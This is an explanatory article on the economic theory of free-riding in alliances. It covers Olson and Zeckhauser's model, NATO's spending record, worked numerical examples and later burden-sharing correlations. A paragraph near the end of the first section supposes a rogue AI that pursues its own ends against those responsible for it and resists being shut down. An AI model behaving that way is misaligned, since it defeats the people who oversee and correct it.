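# Free-riding in alliances: the Olson–Zeckhauser theory, NATO's spending record, and joint defence against a rogue AI

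## What is free-riding in an alliance, and why is NATO the standard case?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance that twelve countries of North America and Western Europe founded in 1949 to protect one another against the Soviet Union. It now has 32 members, and for most of its history they have argued over who should pay for the protection. In 1964, for example, the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product (GNP, an older measure of national income) on defence, while Denmark spent 3.3%. Yet Denmark seemed to have more reason to arm, because it lay close to Soviet-controlled East Germany and could not have held off an invasion alone, whereas an ocean separated most Americans from the front line in Europe.

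Poverty does not explain the gap. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives 1964 figures for fourteen members, and Denmark had the third-highest income per head among them. Luxembourg, just as rich per head, spent 1.7% of its income on its military. The United States had about 60% of the fourteen countries' combined income and did about 71% of their military spending. On the whole, the big members spent a larger share of their incomes than the small ones did, though Portugal, small and poor, spent 7.7%, and West Germany, the second-largest economy, spent only 5.5%.

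The alliance also kept falling short of its own plans. In February 1952, during the Korean War, its governing council met in Lisbon and set a target of 42 divisions ready to fight and 48 more that members could mobilise within thirty days, all by the end of 1954. (A division is an army formation of ten thousand soldiers or more.) At the end of 1952 the allies had 25 ready divisions and 20 in reserve. By April 1953 they were cutting that year's target from 36⅔ ready divisions to 30⅓. In *Lisbon Agreement on NATO Force Levels*, the political scientist Duffield blames the failure mainly on over-optimistic economic assumptions. The goal later settled at 30 divisions in Europe, and the allies missed that too. In 1965 they had slightly more than 26, the closest they had ever come, according to Time's *NATO Tidying the War Room*.

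A missed target is weaker evidence of free-riding than it looks, because governments can announce goals they never wanted to pay for. By 1965 many Europeans had stopped believing in NATO's target. A diplomat at the Paris meeting told Time that nobody expected a war to last more than three days before someone used nuclear weapons, so thirty divisions with supplies for ninety days of combat made little sense. Olson and Zeckhauser wrote only that the members had proclaimed these forces necessary, "rightly or wrongly".

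Some people at the time credited the large American share to superior American morals and blamed other members' shortfalls on irresponsibility. Mancur Olson, an economist at Princeton, and Richard Zeckhauser, a junior fellow at Harvard, first considered a more ordinary explanation: each government might be spending what served its own national interest, given what the others spent. Both men were consultants to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the American military.

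### Public goods, free-riding and the defence burden

Olson and Zeckhauser's explanation starts from the idea of a public good, which comes from the economics of taxation. A public good is something that one member of a group can enjoy without leaving less for the others, and from which no member can be excluded. A dyke around a village is an example. It keeps every house dry, another house behind it doesn't reduce the protection of the rest, and the village can't withhold that protection from a family that refused to help build it.

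Free-riding means contributing less to a shared good because others' contributions already provide it. Suppose a family would have carted forty loads of earth to a shared dyke, but carts only five because its neighbours have nearly finished. The family is free-riding, even though it has done some work and may mean no harm.

A country's defence burden is its military spending as a share of its national income. In 1964, Denmark had a national income of $7.73 billion and spent about $255 million of it on defence, so its burden was 3.3%. Unlike total spending, this measure lets readers compare a small country's effort with a large one's.

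A low defence burden does not prove free-riding, though politicians often treat it as proof. A country free-rides only if it spends less because it can rely on its allies. A government may spend little because its voters are pacifists or because it sees no threat, and it might spend just as little without allies. Showing that Denmark free-rides would require knowing what it would have spent alone, which nobody can observe. This has remained a problem for research on free-riding.

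Lecturers often teach the incentive to free-ride as a game between two countries, as in the University of Warwick's *Burden Sharing in Alliances*. Suppose defending the whole region costs 4 and benefits each country by 3, whoever pays. If the two split the cost, each gains 1. If only one pays, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither pays, both get nothing. Each country therefore does better by not paying and guarding only its homeland, whether the other pays (3 instead of 1) or not (0 instead of −1). As a result, the region goes undefended, even though both would have preferred to split the cost.

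If one of the two countries is larger and has more to lose, its benefit might rise to 5. It will then pay the whole cost of 4 itself rather than go without, and its neighbour will still get a benefit of 3 for nothing. This unequal case is closer to NATO, and Olson and Zeckhauser based their formal model on the same asymmetry.

All this assumes that an alliance's protection works like the dyke. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening severe retaliation, comes close. If Soviet leaders held back because they feared American retaliation, Belgium was protected along with West Germany, and protecting Belgium made West Germany no less safe. Olson and Zeckhauser reckoned that once NATO was defending Germany and France, the extra cost of defending Belgium was negligible. They conceded that if deterrence fails and armies have to fight, extra territory can require more troops, especially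 if it borders the enemy.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that the large members had little hope of excluding anyone from the alliance's protection. By signing a treaty, the large powers give up their best means of bargaining, the threat to leave a stingy ally undefended. That threat is weak even before they sign, since an ally that falls to the common enemy makes that enemy stronger. It is also hard to deny protection to a country that sits behind another member.

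### What the members promise and how they pay

Two of the North Atlantic Treaty's fourteen articles bear on who pays for the common defence. Article 5 commits members to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all, and commits each to assist with "such action as it deems necessary". Article 3 commits them to maintain and develop their capacity to resist attack, separately and jointly, through "self-help and mutual aid". No article specifies a sum of money, a share of income or a penalty.

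*NATO's Response to Aggression Glorious Ambiguity*, from the think tank the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes the two articles as a bargain in which the Europeans got the pledge of collective defence and the Americans got the pledge of self-help. American negotiators also worded Article 5 carefully so that no European adventure could drag the United States into a war. An ally could vote to invoke the article and then offer only words of support.

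That looseness matters for the theory because it gives allies a legal way to leave a member undefended. Roll Call's *Fact-checking Trump comments on delinquent NATO countries* (2024) reported that in February 2024 Donald Trump, then campaigning to return to the presidency, said he had once told the leader of a large NATO country that he would not protect it from Russia if it was "delinquent" in its payments. Olson and Zeckhauser based their case more on interest than on law. They argued that a large ally would hurt itself by carrying out such a threat. An ally that doubts this has a reason to pay that their simplest model leaves out.

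Almost all of the money spent on defending NATO's territory goes through national budgets. Denmark pays for Danish forces and the United States for American ones. NATO (2026) defines defence expenditure as what a national government pays to meet the needs of its own armed forces, its allies' forces or the alliance as a whole. The definition includes military pensions but not civil defence.

Members pay a small share of NATO's costs jointly, by an agreed formula. This common funding covers the headquarters staff, the command structure, and installations that go beyond any one country's needs, such as air-defence communications. For 2024 these budgets came to about $4.1 billion, or about 0.3% of the $1,341 billion that members had spent on their own militaries the year before, according to *NATO's direct funding arrangements* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).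 Members also pay for most of the cost of military operations individually. No member has to contribute, even to a collective defence operation under Article 5, and those that send troops pay for their own deployments.

NATO members do not owe the United States dues for protection, though many people think they do. Aaron O'Connell, a former member of President Obama's National Security Council staff, said in MPR News' *Fact check* (2018) that nobody keeps a ledger of what countries pay and owe. Trump has talked as if members owe dues since his first term, and the word still appeared in July 2026 in the title of a *Washington Examiner* report, *Trump eyeing penalties on NATO allies not hitting defense dues* (Quarshie, 2026).

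The allies set targets for their own defence budgets. In 2006 their defence ministers agreed on a guideline of 2% of gross domestic product (GDP, the measure of national income in newer studies), and in 2025 their leaders agreed on 5% by 2035, part of it for related purposes such as infrastructure. A government that misses a target has spent less on its own defence than it said it would, but it does not owe the United States money, as a fact check carried by NBC Palm Springs (2026) also explains.

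Common funding is the closest thing NATO has to a membership fee, and the American share of it is modest. *How much does the US contribute to NATO?*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, puts that share at 14.9% in 2026, the same as Germany's. The budget is around €5.3 billion, so the United States pays about €790 million, roughly a thousandth of what it spends on its own armed forces. In January 2026 Trump said that his country had been paying "virtually 100%" of NATO. Full Fact suggested that he might have been thinking of the American share of all members' military spending, which was 72% in 2016.

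Talk of unpaid dues is misleading, but the complaint behind it has some merit. American forces help deter attacks on countries that for years spent less on defence than they had agreed to. However, total American defence spending covers military activity worldwide, and much of that would continue without NATO, so counting all of it as a gift to Europe exaggerates the American contribution.

### Why economists keep returning to NATO

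Olson and Zeckhauser meant their theory to apply to any organisation that independent states set up to further common interests, and they also looked at the United Nations and foreign aid. They wrote most about NATO because it used more resources than any other international organisation and illustrated the model most simply. At the United Nations, a committee of experts draws up a formula for each member's assessment, so a government chooses only whether to leave some of it unpaid or give more. In NATO, each government chooses its own military budget, which is the kind of choice the theory is about.

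NATO's members differ enormously in size, which makes the alliance useful for testing claims about large and small allies. American GNP in 1964 was more than a thousand times Luxembourg's. The imbalance persists, with the United States accounting for 52% of the members' combined GDP, according to figures from NATO's latest annual report cited in The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*.

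NATO has also lasted long enough for researchers to follow many of the same countries through the Cold War, the Soviet collapse and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and see how they responded as the danger fell and rose. The allies no longer rank as they once did by the share of GDP they spend on defence. For 2026 NATO expects Lithuania to spend 5.33% and the United States somewhat above 3%, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) from ICDS, an Estonian research centre.

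NATO is also convenient to study because it has published members' defence spending on a common definition since 1963, and its tables go back to 1949. The common definition is useful because national governments count spending differently, and their own totals can differ considerably from NATO's.

The figures have limits that statistical analysis can't fix. NATO is one alliance with one dominant member, and fourteen countries is a small sample. Spending is also an imperfect measure of protection, because a dollar spent on a retired colonel's pension counts as much as a dollar spent on ammunition, though only the ammunition is likely to deter an enemy.

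States may one day face the same choice about defending against a rogue AI, an AI system that pursues its own ends against the will of those responsible for it and resists attempts to shut it down. If such a system threatened many countries at once, they might all gain from a shared defence, and each might still prefer that somebody else paid. Whether they would pay, and which of them would pay most, depends partly on how far one country's effort would protect the rest, as with the dyke, and how far each would have to secure its own computers.

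## How does the theory predict too little defence and unequal burdens?

A government that wants another battalion has to give up something else, such as a hospital or a tax cut. Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that each government keeps buying defence until the value of one more unit to its own country equals the cost of that unit. A country's marginal valuation, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, is the amount of other goods it would give up for one more unit of defence. This valuation falls as the country gets more defence, and it is usually higher in a country with more money left to spend.

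A government that decides this way ignores what the extra battalion is worth to its allies, and the theory's two main predictions follow from that.

### Allies' forces as extra income

Suppose a country has an income of 100, its ally spends 12.5 on defence, and a unit of defence costs 1 in either country. The country has 12.5 units of protection before it spends anything. Olson and Zeckhauser treated this protection as equivalent to 12.5 of extra income. The country is as well off as one with no ally and an income of 112.5, except that it can't use the extra 12.5 for anything but defence.

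When an ally provides more defence, a country is in effect richer, and a richer country normally wants more defence and more of everything else. It can only get more of everything else by cutting its own military budget. In the same way, a household that is given a sack of potatoes by a neighbour eats more potatoes than before but buys fewer.

A country's reaction function gives its defence spending for each level of its allies' spending. Ley explains in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1996) that a country that would spend part of any extra income on defence and part on other things cuts its own defence spending by less than one unit for each unit its ally adds. Total defence spending therefore rises when one ally spends more, but by less than that ally's increase.

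Each ally's spending depends on the other's. The two reaction functions cross at an equilibrium, a pair of budgets at which each country's spending is its best reply to the other's, so neither has a reason to change. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that this equilibrium is stable unless defence is an inferior good, one that countries buy less of as they grow richer.

### A worked example

Olson and Zeckhauser argued with diagrams, but a simple formula makes the sizes visible. Let a country's wellbeing be

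x^(1−a) · G^a

where x is what it has left for everything except defence, G is the alliance's total defence, and a is the weight the country puts on defence. With this formula, a country standing alone spends the fraction a of its income on its forces.

Now give it allies who spend D. Its income Y and its allies' forces together come to Y + D, so it wants a total defence of a(Y + D). It already has D, and its own contribution g makes up the difference:

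g = a(Y + D) − D = aY − (1−a)D

If the result is negative, the country contributes nothing.

Suppose two allies have incomes of 100 and 80, and a is 0.4 for both. The larger country's best response is 40 minus 0.6 times the smaller's spending, and the smaller's is 32 minus 0.6 times the larger's. If the larger country begins by spending 40, as it would alone, the smaller wants to spend only 8. The larger then cuts its budget to 35.2, the smaller raises its own to 10.9, and the larger cuts again to 33.5. Their spending converges on 32.5 for the larger country and 12.5 for the smaller.

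The larger country has 56% of the combined income and pays 72% of the cost. Its defence burden is 32.5%, against 15.6% for its ally. The table compares this outcome with three others.

| Arrangement | Larger country pays | Smaller country pays | Defence each enjoys | Larger country keeps | Smaller country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 40 | 32 | 40 and 32 | 60 | 48 |
| Alliance, each choosing for itself | 32.5 | 12.5 | 45 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
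| Alliance, each paying 40% of its income | 40 | 32 | 72 | 60 | 48 |
| Alliance, equal split of every unit beyond 45 | 46 | 26 | 72 | 54 | 54 |

Even with free-riding, both countries gain from the alliance, including the larger one, which pays more than its proportional share. Each has more protection and more money left over than it had alone.

### Why the total is too small

At the equilibrium, each country values one more unit of defence at 1, which is also what the unit costs. The unit would protect both countries, so it is worth 2 to the pair. Neither buys it, because the buyer would pay the full cost and receive only half of the benefit.

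Olson and Zeckhauser stated the contrast for any number of members. When all of them contribute and each chooses for itself, the result is

valuation of member 1 = valuation of member 2 = … = marginal cost

whereas the best total for the group requires

valuation of member 1 + valuation of member 2 + … = marginal cost

In an alliance of fourteen contributors, the members together would value the last unit bought at fourteen times its cost. This is under-provision, because all members could be made better off if the alliance supplied more of the shared good.

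In the example, the two countries together keep 180 − G, and each country's valuation is a/(1−a) times x/G, where x is what that country keeps. The best total is the value of G at which their valuations sum to 1, which is 72 units. When they act separately, they buy only 45.

How the allies divide the cost still matters. If each pays 40% of its income, they spend 72 in total, and the larger country is clearly better off than before. The smaller one is slightly worse off than when the total was 45, because it now pays 32 instead of 12.5. By the formula, it would agree to pay at most about 30.7 towards a total of 72. A free-rider may therefore reject an arrangement that looks fair and raises the right sum, and the larger country would have to pay more than its proportional share to get agreement.

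The best total is 72 however these two members divide the cost, but only because of the formula used here. In the longer version of their study, which RAND published in October 1966, Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that there are normally many best totals, one for each way of dividing the cost, because the division changes how rich each member feels. An alliance can therefore be sure that it is buying too little without being able to name a single correct amount.

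In 1963 James Buchanan and Milton Kafoglis argued, using vaccination as their example, that people acting separately might spend as much on a shared benefit as an ideal plan would, or more. Suppose that a shot for person B protects person A better than A's own shot does. The ideal plan then adds shots for B, cuts a larger number of A's, and so needs fewer in total. If Buchanan and Kafoglis were right, allies would not necessarily tend to buy too little defence. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967) disputed their argument in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*.

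The objection doesn't apply to the simple model, in which a unit of defence costs the same and protects everybody equally, whoever buys it. Moving a purchase from one ally to another saves nothing in that model. Real forces are less interchangeable, and a Norwegian brigade in northern Norway may do more for the alliance than an American one in Texas. When forces differ in this way, allies can waste money on the wrong mix, and their total spending is a poor measure of how badly they are doing.

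### Why the larger member pays more than its share

Olson and Zeckhauser explained the unequal burdens with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. They first assumed that a country's wish for more defence does not depend on how much it has already spent on defence. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 10 units alone and Little Atlantis would buy 6. If both still bought these amounts as allies, they would have 16, more than either thinks worth the money. Big Atlantis cuts back until the total is 10. Little Atlantis then has more than the 6 it was willing to pay for, so it buys nothing and Big Atlantis buys all 10.

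No other division lasts. If Little Atlantis bought 2 units, Big Atlantis would buy 8, and Little Atlantis could then drop its 2 and still have more than it wanted.

The burdens are less unequal once we account for what each country has already given up for defence, but they are still unequal. Suppose Big Atlantis has two million people and Little Atlantis has one million, all with the same incomes and tastes. If the countries share the cost of defence in proportion to population, Big Atlantis pays twice as much. Everyone then has the same money left and the same protection, so everyone would pay the same amount, say a dollar, for one more unit of defence. That unit is worth $2 million to Big Atlantis and $1 million to Little Atlantis. If it costs $1.5 million, Big Atlantis will want to buy more and Little Atlantis will wish it had bought less. Proportional sharing therefore won't last, even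 though everyone has the same tastes.

The theory therefore predicts that larger allies carry higher defence burdens than smaller ones, to the smaller ones' advantage. Economists call this the exploitation hypothesis. "Exploitation" here means only that the cost falls unevenly, whether or not the smaller ally planned it. The larger ally is sometimes poorer per head, and Olson and Zeckhauser observed that the poorer people then subsidise the richer.

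Olson and Zeckhauser called a country "larger" if it places a higher total value on the alliance's defence, whether because it has a big economy or for some other reason. A country on the enemy's border, for example, may value defence more than an equally rich country far away. The model is very sensitive to such differences. If both countries in the example have an income of 100, but one puts a weight of 0.4 on defence and the other 0.3, the first spends 37.9 and the second 3.4, so the more worried country pays 92% of the bill. A frightened ally with a small economy could therefore carry a heavier burden than a relaxed ally with a large one without contradicting the theory. This makes the theory harder to refute, because its supporters can always say that an ally with an unexpectedly high burden must have been more afraid.

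### The general result, and why the pure model is too strong

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extends the theory beyond two countries and a convenient formula to any number of contributors, under very weak assumptions. It proves that exactly one equilibrium always exists. It also shows that a small shift of wealth among contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged, while a larger shift changes who contributes and therefore changes the total.

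Both effects appear in the example. If 10 of income moves from the larger country to the smaller, each has 90 and spends 22.5 on defence. The total is still 45, because the country that lost 10 cuts its defence by exactly 10 and the other raises its own by the same amount. If 20 instead moves from the smaller country to the larger, starting from the original incomes, they have 60 and 120. The smaller country stops contributing and the larger spends 48, so concentrating income in one country raises total defence.

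Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) review this research in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* and describe what happens when all contributors have the same preferences. Anyone whose income is below a certain minimum gives nothing, and everyone above it gives all of the excess, so all contributors keep the same amount. In the example the minimum is 67.5, so the larger country contributes the 32.5 it has above that, and the smaller contributes 12.5. A third ally with an income of 60 who joined would contribute nothing and still benefit from all 45 units.

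The larger country is thus no better off than its ally, despite its extra 20 of income. If it is larger because it has more people, each of them has less to spend than each person in the smaller country.

The pattern becomes more extreme as the group grows. Faias and colleagues cite a 1988 result by the economist James Andreoni that when there are many potential contributors, only the richest one gives anything.

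The weight of 0.4 kept the arithmetic easy, but no NATO government spends 40% of national income on its forces in peacetime. If a is 0.04 instead, a country with an income of 100 spends 4 when it stands alone and keeps 96, so 96 is the minimum income for contributing. The theory therefore predicts that any ally with less than 96% of the largest member's income will spend nothing. The country with an income of 80 contributes nothing, and total spending is 4, while the best total would be 7.2.

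This is false of NATO. If *a* is set at 0.09 for everyone, to match the American defence burden in 1964, an ally would have needed 91% of American income before it contributed anything. West Germany, the next largest economy, had 16%. The theory therefore predicts that none of the thirteen allies in Olson and Zeckhauser's figures would have had armed forces, yet even Luxembourg paid for some. West Germany would have contributed only if *a* were above 0.84, and the United States would then have spent more than 84% of its income on defence. The theory also wrongly predicts that contributors have equal amounts left after paying for defence. The United States had about $518 billion left, and West Germany about $84 billion.

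Olson and Zeckhauser tested a looser claim than a literal reading of their model implies, that larger members on average spend larger shares of their incomes. They also gave reasons for small allies to spend something on defence. Each extra soldier costs more as a country calls up more of its people, so a small country can get a fair-sized army for the first few per cent of its income. An ally's forces also bring it benefits that the others do not share, such as control over its own territory or colonies.

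These repairs are sensible, but they replace the exact model's bold forecast, which was wrong, with the weaker forecast that big countries will tend to spend more. That tendency could have other causes, such as the worldwide ambitions of great powers.

Olson and Zeckhauser also simplified the model by deliberately leaving out how the enemy's spending responds, since enemies react to one another's budgets with or without an alliance. The model also treats total protection as the sum of all members' forces, which would be wrong for a sea wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch.

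### When burdens should be equal

Olson and Zeckhauser allowed two exceptions to unequal burdens. One arises when defence is a superior good, which in their sense is a good on which a country would spend all of any extra income. An ally's forces count as extra income, so the country takes the whole gain as defence and doesn't cut its own budget when its ally spends more. In the worked example, by contrast, each country cut 0.6 units for every unit its ally added.

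To meet this condition, a country that spends 5% of its income on its forces would have to raise military spending by 20% when its income rose by 1%. No ordinary peacetime military budget grows that steeply with income. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that defence might come close during all-out war or exceptional insecurity, and they pointed to Britain. The British kept up or even increased their war effort between 1941 and 1944, although the United States mobilised and the forces on Britain's side grew enormously, which would have led a free-rider to cut back.

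The case fits, but it covers only one country over three years, during which the demands of the war were also changing. If the reasoning is right, an alliance's burdens should become more equal as its members grow more frightened. The alliance would still have too little defence, because a country that refuses to cut its forces when its ally arms still ignores what those forces are worth to the ally.

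The other exception is marginal cost sharing, in which every member pays a fixed percentage of the cost of each additional unit of the shared good. If the two allies at 45 units agree to split the cost of every further unit equally, the next unit costs each of them 0.5 and is still worth almost 1 to each. Both therefore want to buy exactly 27 more units, which brings them to the best total of 72 and leaves each better off.

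Olson and Zeckhauser credited the economist Thomas Schelling with a similar proposal, which was to fix each country's percentage of the cost and leave the total open. A country with a 10% share would get ten dollars' worth of forces for every dollar it spent. NATO's common funding of depots and pipelines already worked similarly, and Olson and Zeckhauser found that small members paid a much larger share of these costs than of the main defence burden.

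For the allies to agree on how much extra defence to buy, each one's percentage share of the cost has to match what that defence is worth to it. Suppose that the two allies split the cost of additional units in proportion to income, 56 to 44. The larger then wants to stop after 21.6 more units, while the smaller wants to continue to 33.75. Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that countries reveal how much they value defence, but a government has a reason to understate that value if it expects to pay more for showing interest.

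Olson and Zeckhauser also suggested political union as a remedy, because a single government counts the benefit to all its parts. Even a union of the small members alone could help. Suppose the country with an income of 100 has four allies with incomes of 20 each. If the allies act separately, they contribute nothing and the large country spends 40. If they unite, they have an income of 80 and contribute 12.5. The large country then spends only 32.5, and defence rises from 40 to 45 units for everyone.

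### Why a large ally can't simply threaten to stop paying

In the model, each country takes the others' spending as given and does not bargain over it. A large ally might try to do better by threatening to spend nothing unless the others spend more.

With incomes of 100 and 80, such a threat would work if the smaller country believed it. Suppose the larger country commits first, and irrevocably, to spending nothing. The smaller must then defend itself and spends 32. The larger keeps its whole income, gets 32 units of protection for free, and is better off than when it spent 32.5, but total defence falls from 45 to 32. Ley gives the general rule, which Hal Varian proved in 1994, that whoever commits first never contributes more than in the ordinary equilibrium, and the total never rises.

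Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could credibly threaten to withhold its contribution unless a smaller ally gave more. A large country values the alliance's defence more, so it would lose more by carrying out the threat. It would also gain less if the threat worked than a small country making the same threat to a large one, because a small ally has fewer forces to add.

The example supports them once the sizes differ enough. If the smaller ally has an income of 20, a threat could get at most 8 units of defence out of it. The large country would rather pay for 40 units itself than live with 8, so it would be worse off even if its threat succeeded completely. The large country breaks even when the smaller ally's income is about 46% of its own, or about 39% if the weight on defence is 0.09. West Germany's income, at 16%, was far below both levels.

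Together, though, the thirteen allies had about two-thirds of American income. A threat against all of them at once might have been worthwhile, provided they could agree on who should fill the gap. Acting separately, they would have faced the same temptation to leave it to the largest of them.

Olson and Zeckhauser added that some threats can't be reversed once carried out. Suppose the United States cut its defence spending to nothing to teach its allies a lesson. If the Soviet Union was as dangerous as American policy assumed, the United States would lose its independence, and any later savings would be worthless. They contrasted this with a price war, in which a big firm can gain by driving a small one out of business. Members of an alliance usually want others to join, and they lose when one leaves.

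The argument is strongest against the most drastic threats. It is weaker against a milder one, such as withdrawing two divisions from an ally's territory, because the United States would keep its independence and could send them back. Olson and Zeckhauser also accepted that a small member might give way on strategy to persuade others to pay more, or might supply extra forces in return for influence. They thought such deals would leave the general pattern intact, because a country that gets the strategy it wants values the alliance more and spends even more on it.

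### Moral appeals and the uses of distrust

American politicians in the 1960s often told their allies that they ought to pay a fairer share. Olson and Zeckhauser thought these appeals were inappropriate and useless. If the small allies spent little because it was in their national interest, they had no moral fault to correct, and a speech would not change their interests. Olson and Zeckhauser expected the appeals to divide the alliance and, in the long run, to harm the United States.

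Olson and Zeckhauser declined to call the existing shares fair or unfair, since a model of what countries will do can't be used to determine what they should do. They mentioned a doctoral thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou that applied Britain's progressive tax scale to NATO. By that standard, the larger European members paid too much, the small members paid too little, and the United States paid about the right amount.

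Olson and Zeckhauser's case against moral appeals depends on how narrowly governments define their interests. If a government cares about its standing among its allies, public criticism of low spending can make a larger defence budget its best choice. The model allows for this, but Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that such pressure would be weak compared with the money a government saves by leaving defence to others.

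Olson and Zeckhauser also concluded that some distrust among allies can be good for an alliance, a result they called paradoxical. An ally that fears its neighbour, or has quarrels of its own to pursue, keeps more forces than it would for the common cause alone, and those forces may still add to the alliance's strength. Suppose that the smaller country in the worked example insists on spending 20 because it distrusts its neighbour. The larger ally cuts its own spending to 28, and the total rises from 45 to 48. The larger country's share of the cost falls from 72% to 58%, so the distrust has reduced both under-provision and inequality.

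Free-riding is therefore worse when allies want exactly the same thing, because they can rely on one another completely. Olson and Zeckhauser asked how much smaller the forces of NATO's small members would be without their "private fears and quarrels". They advised the United States not to hope for too much unity, because "it might prove extremely expensive".

Olson and Zeckhauser stated the paradox's limits more fully in the RAND version. Allies who distrust one another coordinate badly, so each unit of their forces is less effective, and the alliance may collapse if many members pull away for the sake of independence. The example also overstates the benefit of distrust because it counts all 20 of the smaller country's units towards the common defence. A regiment that guards the border with an ally may be in the wrong place when the common enemy attacks.

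## Do larger NATO allies carry heavier defence burdens?

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the looser form of their prediction on 1964 figures for fourteen members, leaving out Iceland, which has no army. They ranked the countries by GNP and by defence burden and checked how closely the two rankings matched.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks suit NATO because the American economy was more than six times as large as the next largest and would dominate a calculation in dollars.

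### The 1964 test

| Country | Rank by GNP | Rank by defence burden | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| France | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Italy | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Canada | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Belgium | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Denmark | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Turkey | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Norway | 11 | 11 | 0 |
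| Greece | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Portugal | 13 | 2 | 121 |
| Luxembourg | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 232. For n countries, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

With fourteen countries, that gives 1 − 1,392/2,730, or 0.490. If size and burden were unrelated, a figure this high would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Data for 1960, from a different source, gave 0.635.

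Larger members often had higher incomes per head as well, so wealth might have explained the result. Olson and Zeckhauser checked this with Kendall's rank correlation, a similar measure that usually gives lower figures. The correlation between size and the share spent on defence rose from 0.384 to 0.445 when they allowed for income per head. If anything, countries with richer citizens spent a slightly smaller share on defence.

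However, removing a single country can change the result considerably. Portugal alone accounts for 121 of the 232. It ranked thirteenth in size but second in burden because it was fighting to keep its African colonies, and Olson and Zeckhauser called its war in Angola unrelated to NATO's purposes. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. Without the United States, it falls to about 0.36, below the roughly 0.48 required for significance at the 5% level with thirteen countries. Dropping Luxembourg instead has exactly the same effect, because Luxembourg ranked last in both size and burden and the United States ranked first in both. Without either of them, the correlation among the remaining twelve countries is only 0.19.

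Portugal is the easiest country to justify excluding, because it was fighting a colonial war, and that reason doesn't depend on how the exclusion changes the result. Without Portugal and the United States, the correlation is 0.65, above the roughly 0.51 needed for statistical significance with twelve countries. The tendency for larger allies to carry heavier burdens therefore did not come from American spending alone. But the published correlation depends heavily on whether a colonial war counts as part of a country's defence burden.

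Olson and Zeckhauser found a similar tendency at the United Nations. Across 97 members in 1961, the correlation between GNP and the fraction of the normal assessment that a country contributed was 0.404, which is significant at the 1% level. They thought this more striking because a member that falls behind risks its prestige and membership rights, so even a small country has a private reason to pay.

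The results for foreign aid were mixed. Figures for 1960 gave a correlation of 0.770 between national income and the share of it spent on aid. Figures for twelve donors in 1962, which discounted the value of loans, gave 0.439, short of the 0.506 needed for statistical significance. Olson and Zeckhauser left the question open, but suspected that purely national motives, such as ties to former colonies, were weakening the pattern.

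### From the 1960s to 2022

The tendency of larger NATO allies to carry heavier defence burdens had begun to fade by the time Olson and Zeckhauser published their explanation of it. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) lists the earlier tests. Bruce Russett found a significant correlation between allies' size and defence burden in every year he examined from 1950 to 1967, but it weakened markedly from 1961. Two later studies, by Todd Sandler with John Forbes and with Jyoti Khanna, found no significant correlation after 1966, except that the Forbes study found one for 1973, during the Vietnam War. The correlation rose somewhat around 1980 but remained statistically insignificant. Economists usually attribute the change to NATO's new strategy of 1967, which gave small allies more reason to pay for their own forces.

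After the Cold War, the correlation between an ally's size and its defence burden almost vanished. Sandler and Murdoch put it at 0.31 in 1988, 0.05 in 1996 and 0.12 in 1999, and none of their yearly figures is significant. Large allies were cutting their budgets faster than small ones, so the gap in burdens narrowed. Sandler and Murdoch still predicted that unequal burdens would return and that enlargement would make them worse. When they added candidate members to the 1998 figures, the correlation rose as they expanded the list from Slovenia and Slovakia to include Romania and the three Baltic states.

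All six countries joined in 2004, along with Bulgaria, but the correlation did not rise. Sandler and Shimizu report 0.19 for 2003 and 0.14 for 2004 in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*. To fit into NATO's military structure, several newcomers were spending a larger share of GDP on defence than much richer members. Bulgaria spent 2.57% in 2004, and Germany 1.38%.

The correlation then drifted down to −0.02 in 2009 and jumped to 0.27 in 2010. Sandler and Shimizu called this the first hint of exploitation in almost 35 years, although it was not significant. The correlation jumped because many of the poorer allies made sudden cuts after the financial crisis, while the United States, Britain and France kept their burdens much higher. Latvia's burden fell from 2.63% to 1.15% in a single year. A government short of money might make the same cut even if it had no allies to rely on.

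Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, report clear evidence that the large, rich allies carried heavier burdens than the small, poor ones from 2011 to 2017. Zoroğlu (2025), in a chapter of *Three Essays on Institutional Design and the Provision of Public Goods* written with Noah Oerther, extended the test to 2022 and found a weaker and briefer effect. Their correlation peaks at 0.39 in 2012, stays above 0.3 until 2015 and then falls back towards zero. The table gives selected years.

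| Year | Olson and Zeckhauser | Sandler and Murdoch | Sandler and Shimizu | Zoroğlu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.635 | – | – | – |
| 1964 | 0.490 | – | – | – |
| 1988 | – | 0.31 | – | – |
| 1991 | – | 0.18 | – | – |
| 1993 | – | 0.20 | – | 0.23 |
| 1996 | – | 0.05 | – | 0.15 |
| 1999 | – | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2002 | – | – | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2005 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2009 | – | – | −0.02 | 0.23 |
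| 2010 | – | – | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2012 | – | – | – | 0.39 |
| 2015 | – | – | – | 0.34 |
| 2018 | – | – | – | 0.11 |
| 2020 | – | – | – | 0.16 |
| 2021 | – | – | – | 0.06 |
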